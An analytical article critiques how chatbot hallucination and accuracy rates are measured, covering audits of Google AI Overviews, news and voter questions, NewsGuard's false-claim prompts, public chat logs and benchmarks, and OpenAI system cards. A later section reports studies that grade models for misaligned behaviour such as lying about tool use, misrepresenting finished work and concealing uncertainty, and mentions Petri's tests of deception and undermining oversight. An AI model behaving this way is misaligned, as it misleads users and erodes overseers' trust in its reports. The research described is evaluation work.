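*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how a program typed each question into Google, saved the overview and its citations, and retried several times if no overview appeared. GPT-5 then compared the overview with SimpleQA's reference answer, and Oumi's HallOumi++ model checked whether the cited sources supported each claim. Oumi could do the full analysis only where it could find the exact passages that Google cited. That left 1,609 questions for Gemini 3, and the overviews were also right on 91% of these.

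The improvement between the two rounds could be due to chance. Only 158 questions had usable overviews from both Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, and the error rate on these fell from 11% to 6%, a difference of about eight questions.

GPT-5 graded only the fact the question asked for. The overviews contained three claims on average, so more than 9% of them may contain a false statement.

Oumi also found that the cited sources did not support a third of the claims. It calls these hallucinations, but an unsupported claim can be true. News reports said that the share of correct answers that lacked full support had risen from 37% to 56%. In Webb's chart, these figures are shares of all 158 overviews, including the incorrect ones. As shares of the correct overviews, they would be 42% and 60%.

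### Google's reply

Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that one AI had graded another, and that the questions don't reflect what people search for. It told Oumi it prefers SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned version its own researchers made.

Mistakes in the answer key probably account for some of the 9%. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions have errors, which would explain a third of it. GPT-5-thinking with web search matched 95.1% of SimpleQA's answers, so mistakes in the key can hardly explain more than about 5 of the 9 points. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions of the test are within about 3 percentage points of each other, but 3 points is a lot compared with 9.

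The complaint about AI graders casts little doubt on the 91% figure, because comparing a summary with a short reference answer is fairly easy. It matters more for the findings about citations. The hand check of HallOumi that Webb describes covered 25 correct overviews.

Google is right that SimpleQA's questions are unrepresentative. In an independent study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, or 13.7% overall. Those figures imply that only about 8% of the queries were phrased as questions, whereas every SimpleQA prompt is a question.

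Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages. They found that 11.0% were unsupported, including 4.1% that the pages contradicted. Oumi's figure on SimpleQA was 33%. Some of that gap must come from the method, since Oumi checked claims against the cited passages, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the pages. SimpleQA's obscure questions are a likely cause of the rest.

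The same objection applies to the set Google prefers, since all its questions come from SimpleQA. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz quotes Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who called Google's point "somewhat valid" but said that outside evaluation was crucial. Google could settle the question by grading overviews for a random sample of real searches. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology told Ortiz that Google had not published its own comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

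The 91% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well the overviews handled hard questions with a single short answer in February 2026, but it doesn't measure how often a searcher sees a wrong overview.

### Multiplying the error rate by all searches

Many reports used it as one. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* noted that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. The arithmetic is correct as far as it goes. Five trillion a year is 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But the calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that every search is as hard as a SimpleQA question. A better formula is

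wrong overviews = searches × share of searches with an overview × error rate of those overviews

Using the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues measured, the total falls from 51 million to 7 million an hour. If the error rate on ordinary searches were 2% instead of 9%, the total would fall further, to 1.6 million an hour.

Both inputs are uncertain. The 13.7% comes from counting each trending query once, however many people typed it, and Google says it holds back overviews on rapidly changing topics, which are probably more common among trending queries than among other searches. The true share could be considerably higher. Nobody outside Google knows the error rate on ordinary searches. At this volume, even a very reliable product would produce an alarming number of errors, so the total doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the next overview.

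### News questions graded by journalists

In other audits, journalists choose the questions and grade the answers. In an early example from December 2024, 45 BBC journalists reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about current news. They found significant issues in 51% of the responses, as reported in The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*.

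The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages. Of more than 3,000 responses, 45% had at least one significant issue, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Sourcing was a problem in 31%, accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. Some responses had more than one of these problems, so the percentages add up to more than 45%.

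The 20% figure is the closest to a per-response hallucination rate. Quoting the 45% instead would more than double it. The drop from the BBC's 51% to 45% doesn't measure progress, because the later study added other countries and languages. The EBU compares the BBC's own two rounds in a separate chapter.

The questions stand in for the ones people ask assistants about the news. More than 3,000 responses, divided among 22 organisations and four assistants, come to about 35 questions per organisation. A set that small can cover the main stories but not the range of things audiences ask, and a plain percentage of responses gives a common question the same weight as a rare one. News is also a hard subject for models, for the same reasons that any test built from recent events is hard. The 20% figure is a poor guide to how assistants handle requests for recipes or help with a letter.

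The graders knew their subject, which is an advantage over a language model grading with a search tool. They also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences and worry about assistants misquoting them. That doesn't make their judgements wrong, but the term "significant issue" is loose enough that they could have applied it strictly.

A larger test from 2026 has the same difficulty with combined scores. Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers on elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. Judgements of bias are more open to dispute than judgements of fact. In Forum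 AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an example of lost neutrality is an answer in which ChatGPT named Donald Trump as the clearest case of political corruption.

### Questions from voters

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, using real voters' questions, which are closer to natural prompts than questions a journalist invents. In October, 13.9% of answers about the practicalities of voting were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes reporting by NPR, the US public radio network. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

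Accuracy in this test depended more on the product than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Differences between products are easier to see when all the questions come from one narrow subject. The 13.9% is an average over the seven products, so a voter who uses only one of them may get wrong answers more or less often than that.

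Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides found chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. That is the highest of several rates, while the 13.9% is an average, so the two aren't directly comparable. A guide also has more places for a mistake than an answer about one deadline.

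### One falsehood in three kinds of prompt

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods, regularly tests chatbots using only claims already known to be false. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, staff pick ten false claims that are spreading online and write three prompts about each. A neutral prompt asks about the claim. A leading prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for more detail, much like the false-premise questions in other tests. A malign prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, such as a news story that presents the claim as fact. Analysts then classify each chatbot's 30 responses as debunking the claim, repeating it or doing neither.

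The most recent published rates for each style come from *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026), an audit of one chatbot, the free version of the French company Mistral's Le Chat. Blachez tested it in April on ten false claims about the war in Iran. The table shows how many of the ten responses for each style repeated the false claim.

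| Prompt style | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Leading | 6 | 7 |
| Malign | 8 | 9 |

The ten claims are the same in every row, so their difficulty can't explain the differences. In English, Le Chat confirmed only one claim in reply to a neutral prompt, that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had bought a Boeing 747 to turn into a "doomsday" plane. Le Chat cited a fake news site registered a day before it published the story.

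With only ten prompts per style, one failure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The French results add little evidence because they use the same claims. The gap between neutral and malign prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between leading and malign prompts could easily be.

Blachez gives overall rates of 50% in English and 57% in French. Both give equal weight to neutral prompts, leading prompts from people who already believe the claim, and malign prompts from people who want to spread it. If 90 in 100 prompts were neutral, 9 leading and 1 malign, the English rate would be 9 + 5.4 + 0.8, or about 15%. Malign prompts arguably don't belong in a hallucination rate, because a person who requests a fake story about a downed fighter jet gets what they asked for, though the story may deceive later readers.

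NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts by saying that its staff have seen all three kinds of user in practice. That justifies testing each style, but NewsGuard would need to know how common each one is to justify counting them equally.

Even the neutral rate applies only to questions about false claims in circulation. If one prompt in 200 were about such a claim, a 15% rate would add fewer than 8 false answers per 10,000 prompts. The monitor also includes no true claims as controls.

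Whether NewsGuard's audits show chatbots getting better or worse depends on how non-responses are counted. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to The Decoder, so the share of claims they debunked must have risen from 51% to 65%. As a share of attempted answers, repetition rose from 26% to 35%. In its monthly report for June 2025, NewsGuard had used a "fail rate" that combined false answers and non-responses, which was 40% that month (94 false answers and 38 non-responses out of 330). By that measure, the chatbots improved over the year to August 2025, with the fail rate falling from 49% to 35%.

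Rates for single chatbots are even less precise. Euronews (2025) reported August 2025 rates of 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini, which correspond to three and five responses out of 30. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% across 11 chatbots for that month. Each edition uses new claims, so the editions aren't directly comparable.

### Comparing chatbots with ordinary search

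Unlike most audits, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) includes what people would have found without AI. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. They asked six chatbots the 30 questions in July, and NPR graded the responses against NewsGuard's fact checks.

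The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR counted mixed answers as failures. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI wrongly attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point* and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until its sixth paragraph.

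When comparing chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often. A chatbot can therefore have a high error rate on propaganda and still be a better place to ask than a search engine.

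Google called the queries "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, much as it had with SimpleQA. That is a fair objection to using the audit to estimate how often typical users see errors, but the audit was about what happens when someone does ask such a question. Companies also react to such tests. Microsoft's Bing stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries after NPR shared them, so repeating those queries would produce fewer failures even if Bing had not improved on other false stories.

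### Asking the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has used two different sets of questions. In February 2026 its reporters began asking models about claims they were about to debunk. They worded each question neutrally, as a reader might, and asked it again after publishing their article. Full Fact (2026) listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 of them before publication and 6 after. It counted one error when three models said that a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window was real. Full Fact didn't say how many questions the models answered correctly, so an error rate can't be calculated.

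Full Fact had used the models through an *API*, a channel for software developers, instead of the apps. OpenAI objected that this wasn't the typical ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retried them. These are reasonable points about what ordinary users see. But Google retested after Full Fact had contacted it, when new fact checks had appeared online since the first round. Full Fact had seen several models correct their answers by citing its articles.

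Products from the same company can also perform differently, as the British consumer organisation Which? found with Google's AI Overviews and Gemini chatbot.

In October 2026 the charity Full Fact published the first results of its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, which uses ordinary civic questions instead of rumours. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact asked them every day for ten weeks. The benchmark covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Staff graded the responses by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

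The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation associated with the more sensitive ones. But some gave an outdated figure or policy as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. One model did not give a coherent answer.

Full Fact's earlier trial and its benchmark make the same models look very different, largely because the charity chose rumours for the trial and everyday civic questions for the benchmark. A test made of viral falsehoods wouldn't include a question about asylum support that a model could answer correctly for England but wrongly for Scotland. SimpleQA avoids such questions because each of its items must have one answer that doesn't change.

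Daily repetition catches errors that a single round would miss. A model that gets a question wrong one day in seven has a six in seven chance of passing an audit that asks once, but if asked daily for ten weeks it would give about ten wrong answers. Repetition alone can't show why an answer changed. Chance, a new version of the model or a newly published web page could turn a wrong answer on Sunday into a right one on Monday. Asking several times on the same day would help separate chance from the other two.

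Collecting answers for 70 days also does not make up for having only 22 questions. Suppose a model fails on 10% of all civic questions and gives the same answer to each one every day. Its measured rate on 22 randomly chosen questions could differ from 10% by up to about 13 points, however many weeks the test ran. More questions would reduce that uncertainty, but they would still be questions that fact-checkers thought people ask.

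## What public chat logs show

Chat logs record what people actually type to chatbots, while journalists and fact-checkers have to guess. AI companies keep most of their logs private, but researchers have published two collections of about a million conversations each, and other researchers have built hallucination tests from them.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a log of conversations collected by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and programs. Visitors did not need an account, but they had to agree to the collection and sharing of their data, then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, people at about 205,000 internet addresses had just over a million conversations. About 22% of the users were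 in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset of a million conversations held from April to August 2023 on the researchers' own website. Visitors could talk to one of 25 models or compare two side by side. The site was free and needed no registration, and visitors gave consent by accepting its terms of use. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model.

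Neither service attracted a cross-section of the public. Most LMSYS users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes their conversations as evaluation sessions. WildChat's users probably came largely from IT and from Reddit forums where the link was shared. Anonymity may also have encouraged requests that people would not make from a named account, since at least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10% of user messages as toxic. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that heavy users account for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

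Some of the traffic was automated. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts had probably submitted. An enlarged version of WildChat runs to mid-2025, but *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that it contains over 200,000 near-identical transcripts, probably from someone's automated agent. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only the conversations before September 2024 because later months contain huge spikes of similar activity.

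### How the logs differ from current use

Even the enlarged WildChat has no conversations with models newer than GPT-4.1-mini. People adapt their requests to what a chatbot can do, so a log from 2023 has few of the long tasks they now give chatbots. In the original WildChat, 59% of conversations are one prompt and one response. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found more continuous and in-depth use in ChatGPT histories that users had donated to researchers than in WildChat.

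People also ask different questions when a chatbot can search the web. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of conversations with such chatbots, prompts are on average about a tenth as long as in WildChat, and users more often wanted up-to-date information.

Zhao and colleagues classified the first prompts in a sample of English WildChat conversations. About 62% were requests for help with writing, 14% for analysis or explanation, 7% for code, 6% for facts and 6% for mathematics. A test made up of factual questions would represent only about 6% of these prompts, but the other kinds can also lead to hallucinations, for instance when a model invents a statistic for an essay.

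### From a log to a test

Before researchers can use a raw chat log in a hallucination test, they have to remove duplicates and private details, find the prompts that ask for facts, decide whether anyone can check the answers, and draw a sample. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for each step, starting from the first prompts of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Step | Prompts left | Share kept (%) |
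|---|---|---|
| Start with distinct English prompts of at least 32 characters | 516,771 | |
| Remove near-duplicates and prompts with redacted details | 294,333 | 57 |
| Remove prompts that fit no topic group | 151,631 | 52 |
| Remove prompts whose answers a web search can't check | about 70,000 | 46 |
| Keep the prompts that two models rated most useful | about 4,200 | 6 |
| Keep the prompts with the worst answers | 1,000 | 24 |

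Every step changes the mix of questions. Prompts with redacted details, such as personal names, made up 31% of the starting set. Removing them protects privacy, but it probably also removes many questions about public figures. Biography prompts had the highest error rates among OpenAI's three public prompt sets, so removing these questions could make a test easier.

Removing duplicates gets rid of prompts that scripts submitted, but it also gives a question that thousands of people asked the same weight as one that a single person asked.

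The next step removed almost half of the remaining prompts because they didn't resemble enough others to form a group. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues wanted to exclude overly specific, niche requests, but those are likely to cover many of the rare topics on which models make the most errors.

A language model then judged that a web search could not verify the answers to 54% of the prompts. Some of these prompts, such as requests for a story, have no true or false answer. But the researchers also excluded translations and mathematical word problems, which a model can get wrong.

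A test that contains only verifiable prompts can't determine a model's overall hallucination rate, which also depends on the prompts that nobody checked. Suppose 46% of prompts have verifiable answers and a model hallucinates on 20% of those, so the test gives a rate of 20%. If the model never hallucinates on the other prompts, its overall rate is 9%. If it hallucinates on 30% of them, its overall rate is 25%.

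The usefulness ratings removed another 94%. Prompts scored well if they were clear, of interest to many people and answerable without real-time information. Vague questions and questions about today's news would score badly, although real users ask plenty of both. The last step selected prompts that models tended to fail on, so the 1,000 prompts in FactBench, though written by real users, are not a representative sample of what users ask.

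Random sampling changes the mix less. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, removed those that were adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest. It also excluded conversations in which the model had immediately refused. This exclusion suited the paper's purpose but would bias a measurement of how often models abstain.

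### AuthenHallu and its rates by topic

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had people check answers that LMSYS users had received. The resulting dataset, AuthenHallu, has 400 dialogues, each with two queries and two responses.

The researchers kept only English dialogues of exactly that length, without redacted details, flagged content or unusually short or long queries, which left about 48,000. They grouped these by topic and dropped the groups that mainly involved stories or code, because such answers are hard to judge objectively. From the remaining 25,600 dialogues, they sampled 24 topics in proportion to each topic's size. Within each topic they chose the dialogues closest to the centre of the group, so unusual questions were less likely to be selected than in a random sample.

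The annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 responses (31.4%) and in 163 of the 400 dialogues (40.8%). But Ren and colleagues define hallucination broadly. Of the 251 responses, 85 conflicted with the user's request, as when someone asked how to make amphetamines and the model described their effects instead. Such a response is unhelpful but not necessarily false. Another 9 were inconsistent with their context. Counting only the remaining 157, which conflicted with known facts, gives a rate of about 20% of all 800 responses.

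The table shows the rates for half of the topics, using the broad definition.

| Topic | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and number problems | 60 |
| Dates, time and calendars | 60 |
| AI models and machine learning | 42 |
| Grammar and language correction | 40 |
| Medicine and health | 36 |
| Science and environment | 33 |
| Geography and world affairs | 32 |
| Finance and investment | 28 |
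| Life advice | 20 |
| Business emails | 17 |
| Casual conversation | 14 |
| Jokes | 0 |

The rates for individual topics are rough, because 400 dialogues over 24 topics average only 17 per topic. The differences are still large enough to show how much filtering matters. Mathematics is one of the two worst topics, yet FactBench removed mathematical problems as unverifiable. Dropping stories and code, by contrast, may have raised the measured rate. If none of the dropped dialogues contained a hallucination, the rate per response across all 48,000 would be about 17% instead of 31%.

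The judgements are also uncertain. Three people annotated the first 200 dialogues and agreed only moderately (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). One person annotated the other 200.

Ren and colleagues present their results as a realistic picture of how models hallucinate in everyday use, but all the answers date from 2023. Vicuna-13B wrote 46% of the dialogues and GPT-4 wrote only five (1.25%). The 31.4% figure is therefore weak evidence about current chatbots. The order of the topics has probably changed too, since leading models have become much better at mathematics. Researchers could run the same queries on current models, but people would have to check all the new answers.

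### Names that users mentioned

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took only its subjects from a chat log, WildChat, and the researchers wrote the question themselves. They used language models to find the names of people, places, products and other things in the log, then removed names with several meanings and those for which a Google search gave no usable page. For 52% of the 7,917 remaining names, the search results included no Wikipedia page. These include a driving school and a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA.

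The researchers then asked 15 models, the newest from 2024, to write a paragraph about each name, always with the same wording. A program split each response into claims and checked them against the web pages. For the 5,891 names that five leading models all wrote about, the pages supported 95.1% of GPT-4o's claims, but only 39.7% of its responses had every claim supported. Its error rate is therefore about 5% when counted by claim and 60% when counted by response. Both error rates are somewhat too high, because a manual check found that 19% of the GPT-4o claims marked as unsupported were not real mistakes.

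Across all the names GPT-4o wrote about, 88% of its claims about people were supported, compared with 94% of its claims about places. All eight models in a further comparison did worse on names without Wikipedia pages. Models without web search also did worse as names became rarer, while those with search were affected less. With search turned off, three of four search-equipped models hallucinated more, but the fourth hallucinated less.

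The 52% figure may overstate how often people ask about obscure subjects, because it counts each name once, however many people mentioned it, much as Ahrefs counts each search term once. A mention also isn't always a question. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct an email to a driving school may not want to know anything about the school. On the other hand, removing names without usable web pages lowers the figure, because it leaves out the most obscure subjects. The figure is good evidence that people bring up many things that a test based on Wikipedia would miss, but it doesn't give the share of prompts that ask about them.

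### How FactBench ranks and renews its prompts

In FactBench's final step, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ranked prompts by the answers that models had given in the log. A language model split each answer into claims, searched Google for evidence, and marked each checkable claim as supported, unsupported or undecidable. The *hallucination score* of an answer is

H = (U + 0.5 D)/√V

where U is the number of unsupported claims, D the number of undecidable ones and V the number of checkable claims. An answer with 25 checkable claims, of which 3 are unsupported and 4 undecidable, scores (3 + 2)/5 = 1. An answer twice as long with the same proportions scores 1.4. The ranking therefore favours prompts that produce long answers, and the most common topic in the finished set is travel itineraries.

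FactBench sorts its queries into three tiers by the strength of the models that originally answered them badly. In later tests of newer models, the evidence supported 76% of GPT-4o's claims in the hard tier, 81% in the moderate tier and 92% in the easy tier. FactBench and HaluEval-Wild both consist of real queries chosen for difficulty, so they measure a worst-case hallucination rate.

Some of the remaining 24% of claims in the hard tier are also true. When annotators checked a sample of undecidable claims from four models, they found that 57% were true. The grading method affected the share of supported claims more than the tier did. For GPT-4o's hard-tier answers, four methods gave shares of 57%, 67%, 76% and 87%.

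The researchers planned to renew the set every year. New prompts from the logs would replace old ones on the same topics, the latest models would answer the old prompts that remained, and the team would rank everything again. Prompts that new models handle well would drop out, which would keep the set difficult. But a model's score could then stay near 76% for years while hallucinations became much rarer in ordinary use.

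### Checking WildChat against private traffic

None of these tests shows how closely an old public log matches what people do now. OpenAI can check because it has ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) randomly sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat and had a newer model write a new final response for each. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had developed this method for private conversations.

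Sheahan and Carroll did this with five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the five, graded all the responses for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour: eleven types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and eight types of misalignment, such as lying about tool use. The researchers then compared the rate of each behaviour with its estimated rate in *production traffic*, the real conversations users have with a deployed product. These estimates were based on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

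In 100,000 conversations, one case is a rate of 0.001%. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% would produce three cases on average and have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

Ninety-five percent of the predictions from WildChat fell within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. If a behaviour appeared in 0.1% of the WildChat responses, its production rate would usually be between 0.009% and 1.1%. That is a wide range, but the rates of different behaviours varied by a factor of about 10,000, so WildChat could still separate common failures from rare ones. Predictions based on a model's own production data were more accurate, but by less than a factor of two.

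Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models on each behaviour, once by WildChat rates and once by production rates. Across 18 categories, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. With five models, a correlation of 0.6 means that three of the ten pairs are in the wrong order. The agreement was far better than chance, but a developer relying on the WildChat ranking could easily pick the wrong one of two similar models.

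Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. For the misalignment categories, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for "concealed uncertainty", where it roughly tripled. This matters for hallucination because a grader who sees only a confident false answer can't tell whether the model's reasoning expressed uncertainty.

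### What the comparison implies for hallucination

Sheahan and Carroll consider six categories most relevant to agentic use, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. Two of them, "fabricated facts" and "concealed uncertainty", are the categories closest to hallucination. The other four are misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, lying about tools, and "calculator hacking", where a model pointlessly uses web search as a calculator. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger in these six categories than in the rest.

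That average probably depends on a few very bad predictions. An error factor can't be below 1, so the average for the six categories must be at least 37, yet 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. If both figures cover the same predictions, at least one prediction must have been off by a factor of more than 100. Others in the group were accurate. For example, calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 Thinking was about as common on WildChat as in production.

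The post gives no separate error figure for fabricated facts, so the error for that category could be much lower or much higher than the average of the six. An outsider who measured fabricated facts on WildChat would therefore not know how well the result estimates the rate in ChatGPT.

The match is likely to be poor. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Few involved tool use, where a model can invent search results or program output. Questions asked in 2023 also can't cover later events, and a model's own knowledge is weakest on recent events.

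Even a perfect prediction would not give a hallucination rate, because both labels come from a list of misaligned behaviours. They may not cover an unintended error, such as a wrong date that the model's information supported, even though the reader still receives a false statement.

WildChat is more useful for studying hallucination in ordinary short conversations and for finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to test. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to check newer public collections, including those of agentic work, against private traffic in the same way. Publishing the error for each category would let outsiders see how well a collection predicts fabricated facts in particular.

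### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each response contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. They then compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations designed to reveal serious misbehaviour, such as deception or attempts to undermine oversight.

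Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order (a correlation of 0.973). This is surprising, because WildChat is mostly brief, ordinary requests, while Petri's conversations are meant to be extreme.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the methods, but don't know which is right. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that also holds when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may largely reflect common failures, including hallucination, poor handling of uncertainty and excessive compliance. In that case both methods would be measuring general quality, and their agreement would be weak evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour.

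Some of the agreement could also arise because newer models tended to do better on both measures. Any two measures that improve with each generation will rank old and new models in a similar order. Sheahan and Carroll had to use release dates to identify the models behind some points on the Petri chart.

They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so a judge from another developer would be a better check.

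The comparison doesn't show which models hallucinate more, because a response counted as misaligned whether it contained an invented fact or an unnecessary refusal. But the judge described each problem it found, so researchers could use those descriptions to rank the models on false statements alone.

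## What developers find in their own users' conversations

Companies that run chatbots can draw test prompts from their users' current conversations instead of an old public log. They take a representative sample, or they collect conversations in which a user reported a factual error. OpenAI has published results from both methods.

Developers can estimate the typical-user rate from a representative sample of conversations, but not from flagged ones, because those prompts are selected. Flagged conversations do let graders find more errors for the same amount of work. If 5% of ordinary responses contain an error, a grader has to check about 2,000 to find 100 errors. If 40% of responses to flagged prompts contain one, the grader has to check only about 250.

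Users can flag only the errors they notice. They will probably spot a false answer about their own employer but may well believe one about an unfamiliar medicine. A set of flagged answers therefore contains too few of the errors that users are least able to detect. It may also include correct answers that users wrongly disputed.

### A second score for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company again used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and a language model with web access as the grader. The card shows the results in charts, without a table. Marina Lyubimova's article gives the values for three models, and Mashable's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025) adds rates without web browsing. The table combines the figures from both articles, in percent.

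| Model | False claims, browsing on | Responses with a major error, browsing on | Responses with a major error, browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1 | 7.3 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8 | 5.8 | 10.9 |

Mashable calls the figures in the last column average hallucination rates but doesn't name the unit. They are almost certainly shares of responses, because Mashable's figure for GPT-5.2 with browsing is also 5.8%.

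Browsing cut GPT-5's hallucination rate by more than half but GPT-5.1's by less than a third. As a result, on prompts from the same source, GPT-5.1 had a lower rate than GPT-5 when neither model could browse, but a higher rate when both could.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate of 4.5% by claims and 4.8% by responses. Four months later, the model's reported rate was a quarter as high by claims but 50% higher by responses. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models and may vary slightly. Slight variation could hardly explain such large changes in opposite directions, so the company probably changed the prompts, the grader or both.

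The change seems to come from the grader. In August, there were about seven false claims for every response with a major error. In December, there was only about one, assuming responses contained as many claims as in August. The December grader probably ignored small errors that the August grader had counted, or classed more of the errors as major. Longer responses could explain part of the change.

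Someone who compared the two cards would conclude that the rate of false claims fell by 82% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, while responses with major errors became more common. Within the December card, the rate of false claims fell by 27% and the rate of responses with major errors fell by 21%.

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1, in a test with a search tool and the maximum reasoning effort. It described GPT-5.2 in the card as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Both descriptions can be true, because a fall from 8.8% to 5.8% is a third in relative terms but only 3 percentage points. The smaller gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 could be chance if OpenAI used 1,000 prompts per model, but it would be about three standard errors with 5,000. Lyubimova mentions thousands of prompts but doesn't give an exact number.

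### Real legal questions and hard ones

OpenAI also used a language model to pick prompts in five fields where accuracy matters, including law, finance and current events. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate was below 1% in all five. That rate is presumably a share of claims, since 5.8% of responses overall had a major error.

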